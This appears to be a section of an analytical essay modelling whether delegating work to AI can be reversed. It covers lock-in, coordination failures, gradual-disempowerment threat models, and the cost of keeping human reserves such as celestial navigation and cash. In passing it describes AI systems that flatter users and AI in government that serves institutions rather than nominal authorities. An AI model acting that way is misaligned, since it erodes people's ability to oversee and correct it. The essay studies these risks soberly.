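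Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a harder problem, in which all firms would gain from automating less but none would keep a promise to do so. Workers who lose their jobs have less to spend, which lowers every firm's sales. Each of N identical firms keeps the whole saving s from automating a task but bears only 1/N of the lost spending ℓ. Each further task is also harder to automate, at a rate set by k. When neither share reaches 0 or 1, a firm acting alone automates a share

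(s − ℓ/N)/k

of its tasks, while the share that would maximize the firms' total profit is

(s − ℓ)/k.

In the paper's illustrative figures, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. The saving s is then 0.7 of a wage and the lost spending ℓ is 0.35. If we also assume ten firms and k equal to one wage, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for them as a group. The excess eliminates about four-fifths of the profit they could have gained from automation.

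In this model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so the firm would break any agreement to limit automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. The tax on each automated task has to equal the spending that other firms lose as a result, which is 0.315 of a wage in this example. An enforceable 35% cap on automation would have the same effect, though it isn't one of the six policies.

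The trap doesn't depend on a reversal cost. Firms choose only once in the model, but they would make the same choice if they could revise it for free. A society can therefore have more delegation than its firms would jointly choose, even when each firm could reverse its own delegation at no cost.

The seriousness of this problem depends largely on the assumption that workers spend half their income on the product they make, which is plausible for a whole economy but not for insurance. If they spent 5%, ℓ would be a tenth as large, and so would the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly.

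### Path dependence

In the insurance example, an industry in which 60% of insurers have delegated goes back to people when the harm appears, while one in which 90% have delegated does not, even though both have the same technology and costs. This is path dependence, because the industries differ only in their histories.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gives the standard model of lock-in. New users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. In Puffert's version, in *Path Dependence*, a user's favorite is worth 2 more than the alternative when both have the same number of users, and every ten adoptions make a technology worth 1 more. If A happens to get more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer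 B choose A. From then on B gets no new users, so the chance order of early arrivals determines which technology wins.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and no one adopts B. After 90 adoptions, the next user gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if all the earlier users had chosen B.

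Arthur argues that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo this kind of lock-in. An earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once everyone drives on the same side, a small payment to individual drivers won't persuade them to switch, so the government has to find another way.

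The insurers respond to taxes in a similar way. At x = 0.9, returning alone costs an insurer 1.4 a year more than it saves, so none would return under a tax of 1 on each insurer that uses AI. Under a tax of 1.5, the first few would return. This would lower x and make returning cheaper for the others, until the whole industry had returned. The government could then abolish the tax, and nobody would delegate again. A government that tried the smaller tax first might wrongly conclude that taxes don't work.

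### The critics' reply

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that persistence alone doesn't show that a market has failed. An arbitrary choice can last for decades and do no harm. People can also regret a choice without having made a mistake, if nobody could have foreseen that it would turn out badly. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* counts lock-in as a failure only if people pass up a feasible change that they know, or could know, to be worth more than it costs. Liebowitz and Margolis call this third-degree path dependence and think it is rare.

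They also treat getting everyone to agree as a real cost. At x = 0.9 with the original scarcity term, a joint return gains each insurer 2.2 a year, which is worth 22 at 10% interest. If organizing the return would cost more than 22 per insurer, the insurers are right on this view to stay delegated. With the higher scarcity term, they are right to stay even if organizing is free. But the definition also covers opportunities missed in the past. If people knew about the harm when only half the industry had delegated, and could have organized a return cheaply, the failure happened at that point.

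Whether a joint return is worthwhile depends on whose costs are counted. Some of the scarcity term may be higher pay for the few remaining claims handlers, which the insurers lose but the handlers gain. If this extra pay makes up more than 1.4 of the 6.4 a year, a joint return is worthwhile for society even though the insurers would lose money.

Liebowitz and Margolis think failures seldom last, because somebody can profit from ending them. In Arthur's second example, an owner of technology B could make it as attractive as A by paying the first ten users 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90. A hundred users would get 300 more in total from B than from A, so the owner could recover the 90 by charging later users.

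This remedy helps human work less, because no one owns that work. An AI vendor can sell below cost for years to win customers and raise its prices later. An insurer that paid to rebuild the supply of claims handlers couldn't stop its rivals from hiring them. A professional association might do better if all its members contributed, but it would first have to persuade them to.

Puffert's strongest case against the critics is Britain's small coal wagons, which stayed in use until the middle of the twentieth century. He cites Scott's estimate that larger wagons and the equipment to handle them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But the mines and other businesses owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry old ones or compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced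 a large proportion of the wagons. The small wagons went out of use only after the government had nationalized both the railways and the mines.

The case seems to pass Liebowitz and Margolis's test for a real failure, but Puffert notes that Scott didn't ask whether the necessary changes in law and ownership would have been worth their cost. The wagons at least show that a whole industry can keep a costly arrangement for decades and drop it soon after one owner takes control.

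In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets have no empirical support, but add that less is known outside markets. Their skepticism is therefore weakest for benefits offices, courts and armies, where no competitor can make a profit by offering something better. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about such institutions.

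### What a government can do that a firm can't

A government can order every firm to return on the same date. In the insurance example, this removes the loss to rivals and cuts the yearly cost from 6.4 to 2.8. The order works whether the harm falls on the insurers or on their claimants. Because the government can punish firms that break the rule, it also solves the problem in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

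A government order to return doesn't produce trained people. If the government gave the 90 insurers a month's notice, 7,000 posts would be left empty. It could instead set a date several years ahead and finance training until then. With the higher scarcity term and x at 0.9, a training program that halved the scarcity term would cut the cost of a joint return from 6.4 to 3.7 a year for each insurer. The program would benefit society as a whole only if it cost less than the 27 per insurer that it saves. It might, because firms train too few people when they fear that rivals will hire them away.

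A government could also require insurers to accept claims in a form that people can read, though this may not need a law. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes other ways to make products work together: companies can negotiate a standard in an industry body, follow a leading firm, adopt a standard gradually through separate decisions, or use converters. A converter that turned AI-readable claims into ordinary documents might let one insurer go back without waiting for the rest.

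Private companies have sometimes made a much larger change by cooperating. By the 1870s, North America had six widely used railway gauges (the distance between the rails). According to Puffert, a common standard emerged quickly once demand for long-distance transport grew, as railways merged into larger systems and independent companies cooperated. Railways gained directly from a shared gauge, so they resemble the insurers that bear the harm of AI themselves.

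Cooperation is harder with many small participants. Puffert describes farmers who could control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals, but only if their neighbors did the same, because pesticide drifts between fields. Where many farms lie close together, the cost of persuading everyone often prevents the change. New pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes disrupted chemical control. By analogy, a widespread AI failure might lead an industry to return work to people after years of negotiation had failed, though it would not increase the supply of trained staff.

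### Competition between states

A government's order stops at the border. Suppose insurers compete as closely with foreign companies as with domestic ones, and 90% have delegated in every country. If a country with a share g of the world's insurers orders its own to return, the share still using AI falls to 0.9 × (1 − g). With the original scarcity term, the yearly cost to each of its insurers is

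2.8 + 4 × 0.9 × (1 − g).

A country with a tenth of the insurers would impose a cost of about 6 a year to save 5. The order is worthwhile only if g is above about 39%, so most countries would be in about the same position as a single firm.

The calculation is less discouraging for work that faces no foreign competition. A benefits office doesn't lose claimants to an office abroad, so a government could order caseworkers back into every such office without waiting for other countries. It could also hold foreign insurers selling policies in its market to the same rule as domestic insurers. That would protect domestic insurers at home but not in their export markets.

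In defense, by contrast, competition between states may prevent a return to human control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states which rely on people for defense, economic development or regulation may lose ground to those that give AI more power, and that first-mover advantages encourage early and aggressive adoption. A government that put people back in charge of its air defenses couldn't make a hostile neighbor do the same. If slower human decisions could lose a war, the government might keep the AI system even after serious accidents.

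States could sign a treaty to return together. If each would rather return as long as the others did, the treaty would mainly need inspections to reassure them, as with the insurers that bear their own harm. But if a state could gain a military advantage by secretly keeping its AI systems, it would have a reason to cheat whatever the others did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's solution for firms in that position is a tax, but no government has the authority to tax states. The treaty's members would have to punish cheating themselves, for example through trade sanctions, and the punishment would have to outweigh the military advantage.

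## How reversal costs change conclusions about disempowerment

Even a government that could order people back to work would have to consider the reversal cost. That cost affects how much work people delegate to AI, how badly AI must perform before anyone takes the work back, and whether people can regain their lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment "global and permanent" in their executive summary, but whether it would be permanent depends heavily on the assumed reversal cost.

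### Four assumptions compared

In an invented example, an organization has 100 tasks that AI could do, and running AI costs 1 a year per task. When AI is at its best, the yearly value of having it do a task, P, is spread evenly from 0 to 2.5 across the tasks. Then bad news cuts every value by either half or three quarters.

The table shows how many tasks AI does at each point in Dixit's model, using his volatility and discount rate. The first row has no switching costs. In the other rows, delegating a task costs 4. Reversing the delegation also costs 4 in the second row. In the third row, the reversal cost starts at 4 and rises to 20 by the time the news arrives. In the last row, it is more than 40.

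| Reversal cost | AI at its best | Value falls by half | Value falls by three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Rising | 32 to 38 | all of them | all of them |
| Prohibitive | 31 | 31 | 31 |

A moderate switching cost makes the organization more careful at first, but after the milder bad news it has nearly twice as many tasks with AI as it would if switching were free. A prohibitive cost leaves fewer tasks with AI than the moderate one after the same news, because the organization delegated less to begin with. The organization's response to bad news differs between these two costs only when the news is severe.

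People get the work back immediately in the first row and after heavy losses in the second. In the third, they would have got all of it back if the severe news had come while reversal still cost 4. Later, the organization prefers to stay with AI, although a government could still order a return at a cost of 20 per task, which equals twenty years of running costs. Reversal is still possible when its cost is "prohibitive", but the organization would rather pay for a worthless AI system forever than pay to leave it.

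A reversal cost that rises because people lose skill need not become prohibitive. Park and colleagues write that even removing the AI completely can't restore human capability when it approaches zero, but in their own equation, people who stop delegating relearn from any level above zero.

### The chance that anyone ever goes back

The table assumes that bad news arrives, but the chance that it does depends on the trend in P. Suppose P follows a geometric Brownian motion with trend μ and volatility σ, and an organization has just delegated at the upper trigger, P_H. Let h(P) be the chance that P ever falls to the reversal trigger, P_L.

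Today's estimate of that chance must equal the average of tomorrow's estimates, since otherwise one could improve it without any new information. This gives the equation

½σ²P²h″ + μPh′ = 0.

Its solutions combine a constant with P^(1 − 2μ/σ²). If 2μ/σ² is greater than 1, the exponent is negative. The chance must be 1 at P_L and fade to nothing as P grows very large, so the constant drops out. At the moment of delegation, the chance of ever going back is

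(P_L/P_H)^(2μ/σ² − 1).

If 2μ/σ² is 1 or less, the chance is 1. Growth is then too weak to keep P permanently clear of the lower trigger.

With μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the exponent is 3. If the reversal trigger is half the delegation trigger, the organization has a 12.5% chance of ever going back. If the reversal trigger is 90% of the delegation trigger, which requires very low switching costs, the chance is 73%. In the table, σ stays at 0.1 and the trend, μ, varies.

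| Yearly trend in P | Trigger ratio 0.5 | Trigger ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | 12.5% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 39% |
| 10% | almost 0 | 14% |

A ratio of 0.5 is realistic for Dixit's central case. With a 2% trend, his four conditions put the triggers at about 1.33 and 0.67. The last two rows assume the ratios, because his model has no solution when P grows faster than the discount rate.

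When the upward trend is strong, reversal is rare even if it is cheap. At 10% growth, six organizations in seven would never go back. Once AI is much cheaper than people, making reversal free doesn't make it much more common. If P has reached twice the running cost and grows at 2% a year, the same formula gives a one-in-eight chance that people ever become the cheaper choice again. A record with few reversals is therefore poor evidence that reversal is expensive.

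The result also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. In the first column, a slowdown from 2% to 1% quadruples the chance of a return. P would also grow more slowly if displaced workers accepted lower wages, since AI would then save less.

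Without a trend, a return is certain but may take a very long time. In Dixit's central case, the average wait is 130 years, and only about a third of delegations end within 30 years.

### Handing control back and forth

When reversal costs are low enough, an organization may switch back and forth many times. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a project that alternates between an AI agent working alone and a person who directs the work with AI's help. Each error by the agent makes further errors more likely for a while, so the person has reason to step in after a recent cluster of errors and to step back after a period with few. Each handoff incurs a fee, which is the same in both directions.

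Yan and colleagues trained a controller to decide how urgently to switch, then ran it on 4,096 simulated projects from each starting arrangement. The table gives the share of time under human direction.

| Handoff fee | Projects starting with AI | Projects starting with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 45.4% | 58.1% |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Twice the baseline | 43.0% | 82.5% |

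Doubling the handoff fee makes the starting arrangement matter much more. The gap between the two columns widens from 12 percentage points to 39 because each project tends to stay where it began. A higher fee therefore favors whoever already has the work, whether that is AI or people.

Halving the fee makes almost no difference. The number of handoffs falls slightly, though one would expect it to rise. Yan and colleagues trained a separate controller for each fee, and their margins of error leave out differences between training runs, so small changes like this may be noise.

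The cost of human work has a larger effect. When Yan and colleagues raised the fixed part of that cost from 25% below the baseline to 25% above, human time fell from 76% to 14% in projects that started with AI and from nearly 100% to 19% in the others. Subsidizing handoffs might therefore do less to keep people involved than subsidizing their wages.

These projects are synthetic, and the model leaves out two possibilities that matter for disempowerment. The person may get out of practice when the AI has been in charge for a long time, and the controller may become unable to ask for control back.

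### When the people harmed can't order a return

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. Humanity has no defined central authority, so this capacity is spread over many people and institutions, and they can lose it as delegations that each seemed reasonable accumulate. In that case a low reversal cost may not help, because nobody is in a position to reverse the delegations.

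The earlier formula can show how much this matters. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that the people who would order a return permanently lose the power to do so. The equation for h becomes

½σ²P²h″ + μPh′ = 0.03h.

With σ at 0.1 and no trend, the solution that fades as P grows is P^(−2), so the chance of a return is the trigger ratio squared. At a ratio of 0.5, it drops from certainty to 25%. At 0.9, it drops only to 81%. With a 2% trend, the two chances are 5% and 63%. (This holds the triggers fixed, although an organization that foresaw the danger might act sooner.)

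A lower reversal cost therefore protects people from losing the power to reverse delegation, even when the cost isn't what threatens that power, because they reverse sooner and have less time in which to lose it. A moderate cost that would only delay reversal in Dixit's model can prevent it altogether if people are losing authority in the meantime.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that delegation itself causes the loss of power. Institutions focus on whatever crisis is attracting attention, and human deliberation looks slow compared with AI, so they bypass deliberation. Each time, they lose some of the expertise and standing needed to challenge AI's decisions. People keep their votes and formal authority, but eventually nobody understands the decisions well enough to contest them.

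Sahoo writes the institutions' capacity to contest AI decisions as C, which changes each year according to

C_{t+1} = C_t × (1 − δD_t − α·1[C_t unused]).

D is the share of decisions delegated. The last term applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. At Sahoo's baseline values, δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09, institutions that delegate everything and leave their capacity idle lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year and have about 6% of the original left after 15 years. Delegation also rises as capacity falls. Sahoo argues that below some threshold, institutions won't rebuild capacity because AI systems offer a better return than investing in people.

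The simulations reach this threshold after 15 to 20 years at the baseline values, 40 to 50 years with slower erosion, and 8 to 12 years with faster erosion. Combining formal procedures for contesting AI decisions with rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delays it to between 25 and 35 years. Sahoo treats the threshold's appearance in every scenario as evidence that it isn't an artifact of the parameters.

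The lack of recovery may be an artifact of the equation, which has no term for growth. Capacity can't rise, so no choice of δ and α could have produced a recovery. Sahoo also reports that a full redesign of institutions leads capacity to recover, which the printed equation can't reproduce, so the simulations probably contain something it omits.

Adding even slow regrowth changes the result. If training restores 5% of the missing capacity every year, capacity under complete delegation settles at about 23% instead of vanishing. If delegation stops and people start using their capacity again, it climbs back past one half in about nine years. Whether the loss is irreversible then depends on whether 23% is enough to stop delegation, which the equation doesn't determine.

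The evidence for Sahoo's erosion rates is thin. One of the sources for the cost of disuse is a psychology paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which suggests the opposite. The main historical test uses the US federal budget, where Sahoo finds that inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which can't be right because that total is trillions of dollars. A budget can also shrink without the government losing its ability to govern, and nearly all of the period came before governments could delegate much to generative AI.

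The verbal argument is more persuasive than the model. A legislature whose staff rely on AI to explain the benefits system may not notice that the system is refusing valid claims or, if it does, may not know what to order instead. A right of appeal protects people only if someone can judge the appeal, and Sahoo adds that a formal right to object can make the problem worse. Claimants see their objections logged and apparently reviewed, and may not realize that the reviewers are AI systems that uphold almost none of them.

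### What counts as a permanent loss

By most of these accounts, people could lose influence for decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. Surviving people must have lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and must permanently lack realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets this test.

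Meaningful influence, in their sense, requires that people have a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates, but not that they supervise every decision. A country could let AI decide every benefit claim and easily meet this standard, as long as its legislature could still understand the system and replace it. Keeping caseworkers in every office wouldn't be enough if they had to approve whatever the AI recommended and nobody could change that rule.

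Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against concluding that a loss is permanent because it has not been reversed by some date. In Dixit's central case, about two thirds of delegations would look permanent to an observer who waited 30 years, yet all of them would eventually end. To show that a loss is permanent, one has to explain why the ways of reversing it will remain unavailable.

The word "realistic" leaves room for disagreement. If a return is physically possible but costs more than anyone will ever agree to pay, it is hard to say whether the means of restoration exist. The answer depends largely on who would have to pay. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while AI directs a growing share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and energy. A reversal cost that is moderate for people who are still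 rich could be prohibitive for people who struggle to buy food.

### What a moderate cost can and can't support

A moderate reversal cost is enough to explain why organizations keep AI systems that have become worse than people, and why they may do so for decades. Some conclusions hold without any reversal cost. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate more than is good for them collectively even when switching is free. With a strong upward trend, delegation usually lasts because nobody has a reason to end it.

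A whole industry can be stuck with AI that every firm regrets only if giving up AI alone costs a firm more than giving it up together with the others, as in the insurance example. Skills are lost for good only if people can neither relearn them from nothing nor find anyone to teach them. A moderate reversal cost doesn't establish either condition.

For disempowerment to be permanent as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, one of two further conditions must also hold. Either the cost of return must stay too high for everyone, or the people who want to return must permanently lose the power to order it. The models of switching costs and skill loss offer little support for the first condition. The second is more plausible, but formal models of it are the weakest, because Sahoo assumes the conclusion in the equation instead of deriving it.

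### Would people respond in time?

Skeptics doubt that people would let disempowerment go that far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and, with AI's help, to respond better than they could today. It also argues that people would have a strong reason to act if they were all losing influence. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales is similarly hopeful about the related danger of power-seeking AI, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risks.

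That reply works well if reversal is free or moderately costly and people keep the authority to order it. It is weaker if the cost rises over time, because reversal becomes more costly while people learn about the problem. Even a strong shared interest may not be enough, as in the insurance example.

In the notes, the author also finds it more plausible that a small group of people would end up with power than that everyone would lose it. Even if AI takes all the jobs, people still own the capital and can tax whatever AI earns. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and if they had truthful AI advisers, they would see their own loss of control coming and could agree to prevent it. The author guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned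 AI.

When a small group holds power, though, most people also suffer a lasting loss of influence. This loss doesn't depend on a reversal cost, because the group could hand decisions back at any time but doesn't want to.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that holding formal power does not guarantee real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king long ago lost any say over how the government spends it. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. He also points out that property rights and taxes protect people only while the state enforces them, so the argument about capital depends on the state continuing to act in people's interests.

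Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, his son regained the throne on stricter terms, and James II lost it again. This history gives some support to both sides. People who are losing power do notice and resist, and they sometimes win part of it back, but these kings lost far more by resisting than the expense of retraining some staff.

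According to the notes, reversal may also be undesirable. People can be selfish and incompetent, and if AI systems are well aligned with human interests, refusing to let them decide could be a serious mistake. On this view, a delegation that nobody reverses may be a success. But people can't be sure in advance that a system is well aligned, and the ability to take decisions back is most valuable if the system turns out not to be.

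The author also tries to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree to take back control, and rival countries can't verify what each other's AI systems will do. Meanwhile, people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that warn them. The author still doubts that beliefs would change that much. If they did, making reversal easier would achieve very little, because people would be able to take back control but would no longer want to.

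## Paying to keep a human alternative ready

People who want to be able to take work back can pay to keep reversal cheap. Dixit remarks that a firm may accept higher running costs in exchange for lower sunk costs, and that this trade is worth more when uncertainty is greater. His model can give a rough figure for delegation. Suppose returning work to people costs ten times the AI system's yearly running cost. In Dixit's central case, an organization that has not yet delegated would accept running costs about 6.5% higher if this made returning the work free. If volatility doubles to 0.2, it would accept running costs about 16% higher.

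The extra running cost works like an insurance premium. An organization might pay it to keep some people in practice, to maintain the screens and manuals they need, or to have a contract it can leave early.

### When a reserve pays for itself

Let c be the yearly cost of a reserve and p the chance in any year that the organization will need to take the work back. R₀ is the reversal cost without a reserve and R₁ the cost with one. D₀ and D₁ are the losses from downtime, while nobody can do the work properly. The reserve is worth keeping if

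c < p × [(R₀ − R₁) + (D₀ − D₁)].

The discount rate cancels out if these quantities stay constant, because it shrinks future payments and savings in the same proportion. In practice the saving probably grows over time. A reserve adds little in the first year, when former staff still remember the job, but an organization that waits to create one until it needs it may find that the people who could have staffed it have left.

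Suppose the benefits office has caseworkers decide 5,000 of its 100,000 claims a year. At $56 a claim instead of $40, this costs an extra $80,000 each year, and the office spends another $120,000 each year on manuals, screens and training. Keeping this reserve of caseworkers cuts the reversal cost from $3 million to $1.5 million and the downtime from nine months to four. If each month of downtime costs $500,000, the reserve saves $4 million per reversal. It therefore pays for itself if the office expects to need it more than once in 20 years.

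Offices that use the same AI system might all lose it on the same day, as Fable 5's customers did. They would then compete for the same recruits, and an office without a reserve might wait two years for staff. If that delay raises the saving from a reserve to $10 million, the reserve pays for itself even when the yearly chance of losing the system is as low as 2%.

Offices could also share a reserve. In the table, ten offices split the cost of one $200,000 team that can rescue one office a year, and each office has a 4% chance of needing it.

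| Per office, per year | Own reserve | Team shared by ten offices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected saving if offices fail independently | $160,000 | $134,000 |
| Expected saving if all fail together | $400,000 | $40,000 |

An office should share a team rather than pay for its own if failures are independent, but it does better with its own reserve if the offices always fail together, because the shared team can help only one of them. Members of an industry who all plan to call the same contractors are relying on a shared team, whether or not they have considered how their failures would coincide.

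### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy let a manual skill lapse and later restored it. According to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the Naval Academy cut its full course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in 1998, after satellite navigation made the skill look outdated. The fleet ended all training in the skill in 2006. Ship navigators started learning it again in 2011 and Academy students in 2015, mainly because the Navy feared cyberattacks. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, adds that electrical faults and satellite malfunctions could also leave a ship without its usual navigation.

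Restarting was easier because others had kept up celestial navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and shared its materials, and the Naval Academy still had its sextants. Retired navigators were a less lasting backup. Terry Carraway, a retired navigator, set up a foundation in the early 1980s, partly to stay in contact with people who could teach the subject in an emergency. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway told AP, the old navigators had died. A benefits office that planned to call back its former caseworkers would eventually face the same problem.

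The Academy's new lessons lasted three hours, too short a time to make anyone skilled with a sextant. The Navy trains its ship navigators much more thoroughly. DVIDS's *Steering the Fleet* reports that their general navigation course, which includes celestial practice, has grown from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and that ships must practice celestial navigation when crossing the open ocean. In 2022 the USS Essex sailed from Hawaii to San Diego without electrical navigation tools. It stayed within a nautical mile of its intended position for most of the voyage, according to SlashGear's *No Radar Or GPS*.

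Maritime Institute, a private school, lists its three-week course *Celestial Navigation (Operational Level)* at $3,500. At that price, training two people per ship would cost $7,000 plus their wages. If the Navy repeated the training every two years, the fees would average $3,500 a year per ship. If a ship had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of needing the skill, those fees would be worth paying to avoid a loss of $3.5 million, which is a tiny fraction of the price of a warship.

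### Keeping cash usable in Sweden

Sweden is trying to preserve cash, even though most people seldom use it. Cash accounts for about one shop purchase in ten, down from one in four in 2010. In a bill, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), the government explains that some people can't use digital payments and that everyone may need an alternative when digital systems fail. It argues that a payment method meant for a crisis must also work in normal times.

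Since January 2021, Sweden's six largest banks have had to provide places to withdraw cash and deposit shops' takings. Parliament then voted to require food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed checkouts from July 1, 2026, with some exceptions, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*.

The inquiry behind the bill thought it would be almost impossible to set up a cash system once a crisis had begun. It estimated that banks would pay between 33.5 and 68.8 million kronor to keep the transport company Loomis serving businesses nationwide. A shop that had to start taking cash might pay 71,000 kronor a year for a till system and cash collection. Regelrådet, the council that reviews the expected effects of Swedish rules on business, reports these figures in its opinion *Yttrande över promemorian Kontantutredningen* (2025). The council accepted the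 cost estimates but found the impact assessment as a whole inadequate, partly because it included too little about alternatives.

The estimate for the banks appears to be yearly, which would make the upper figure about 6.50 kronor per resident. If the yearly chance of a long failure of digital payments is 1%, the reserve would have to save about 650 kronor per resident in such a failure to justify that cost. The required saving is probably higher, because this calculation leaves out the other costs of cash to banks, shops and the state.

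The reserve worked poorly when part of it came under strain. In 2025 Bankomat, a company owned by the banks, took over its own cash transport from Loomis. Between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). The banks still met their legal target for access to withdrawals, largely because the official count includes ICA supermarkets, according to a county authority. Only customers of two banks can withdraw cash there, and only if the shop thinks it has enough in the till.

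Sweden is also building a reserve that doesn't depend on cash. In October 2025 the central bank and the payments industry agreed to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card when the internet is down. The aim is to cover disruptions of up to seven days. An organization that uses AI could keep a second AI system from another vendor, which might be cheaper than keeping people ready. The second system would help if the first vendor failed, but not if both systems had the same fault or a court required a human decision.

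### Manual flying

Airlines can maintain part of their reserve during normal work, since pilots can switch off the autopilot on scheduled flights in good weather. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage this, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. US rules now require airline pilots to practice certain maneuvers by hand in a simulator, including a departure and an arrival on instruments.

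Merely encouraging pilots to practice may achieve little, because few of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied practiced flying fully by hand. Required simulator sessions are more dependable, but they take pilots and expensive equipment away from other uses.

### Why firms may hold too little

A firm compares the cost of a reserve with the losses it would bear itself. Suppose an insurer has the same reserve costs as the benefits office and a 4% chance each year of needing to go back at the same time as its rivals, in which case the reserve would save $10 million. If customers would otherwise bear $6 million of that loss, the insurer counts only the other $4 million. The reserve is then worth $160,000 a year to the insurer, less than its $200,000 cost, although it is worth $400,000 a year to the insurer and its customers together.

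Competition adds to the problem. The insurer pays for its reserve in every quiet year while its rivals can charge less, and if they all fail together, its customers have nowhere better to go. In a crisis, rivals could also hire away the people it had kept in practice. But if it were the only insurer still able to settle claims, it could win a lot of business. This gives firms some reason to prepare, though probably not enough when crises are rare and customers can't tell in advance which insurer is ready.

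According to Regelrådet, the inquiry found that the 2021 law had led Swedish banks to supply the legal minimum of cash services instead of what society needed. The Riksbank wrote in 2024 that the banks met their duty to take in shops' cash almost entirely through deposit machines. These machines don't accept coins and have low limits, which the Riksbank later put at around 500 to 1,000 kronor a day. The banks' trade association, Finance Sweden, replies that the state should take more of the responsibility, given that one company had a monopoly on transporting cash.

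Government organizations can also spend too little on a human reserve. The US Navy dropped celestial navigation even though it had no competitor charging less. A reserve costs money in every budget, but its benefit may not appear until long after the people who approved it have left their jobs.

### Reserves that exist only on paper

The decision rule assumes that the reserve works. If the chance that it works is r, the expected saving has to be multiplied by r. With a 4% chance that all the offices fail together, the benefits office's $200,000 reserve is worth its cost only if it has at least a 50% chance of working. The office could instead spend $50,000 a year on a list of employees who used to decide claims and a yearly briefing for them. If there is a 10% chance that they could take over, the expected saving is only $40,000, so the office would do better with no reserve.

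A reserve that exists only on paper can also encourage delegation, because organizations in Dixit's model delegate sooner when going back costs less. An organization that wrongly believes its reserve has removed the reversal cost will delegate too early and discover the real cost when it tries to go back.

A formal requirement to stay in practice doesn't ensure that people do. The U.S. Naval Institute has published a complaint that most sextants on Coast Guard ships are inventoried more often than officers use them, although policy requires the largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation. Staff who only watch an AI system decide claims could similarly lose their ability to judge claims themselves.

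The benefits office can reduce this risk by giving its reserve caseworkers real claims chosen at random, so that they see the hard ones. It should probably give all 5,000 claims to a few full-time caseworkers rather than spread them across a larger staff, since the models of skill decay suggest that even a fifth of the work may be too little practice for one person. Comparing the caseworkers' decisions with the AI system's could also reveal faults, which might justify part of the cost even if the office never goes back to human decisions.

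Even a skilled reserve may be too small. If caseworkers decide 5% of claims, each of them would have to train about 19 others before the office could do without AI. The office could find out how long this takes only through a limited trial, such as switching the AI system off in one district for a month.

### What the rules on AI require

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. But the article doesn't require an authority to keep enough caseworkers to decide claims after someone has stopped the system, so an office with one trained supervisor and no caseworkers might comply.

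Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions, either by moving to another supplier or by bringing the service in-house. Such a plan would protect a bank whose AI vendor failed, but "in-house" can mean an AI system on the bank's own computers, so the plan need not include anyone who can do the work by hand.

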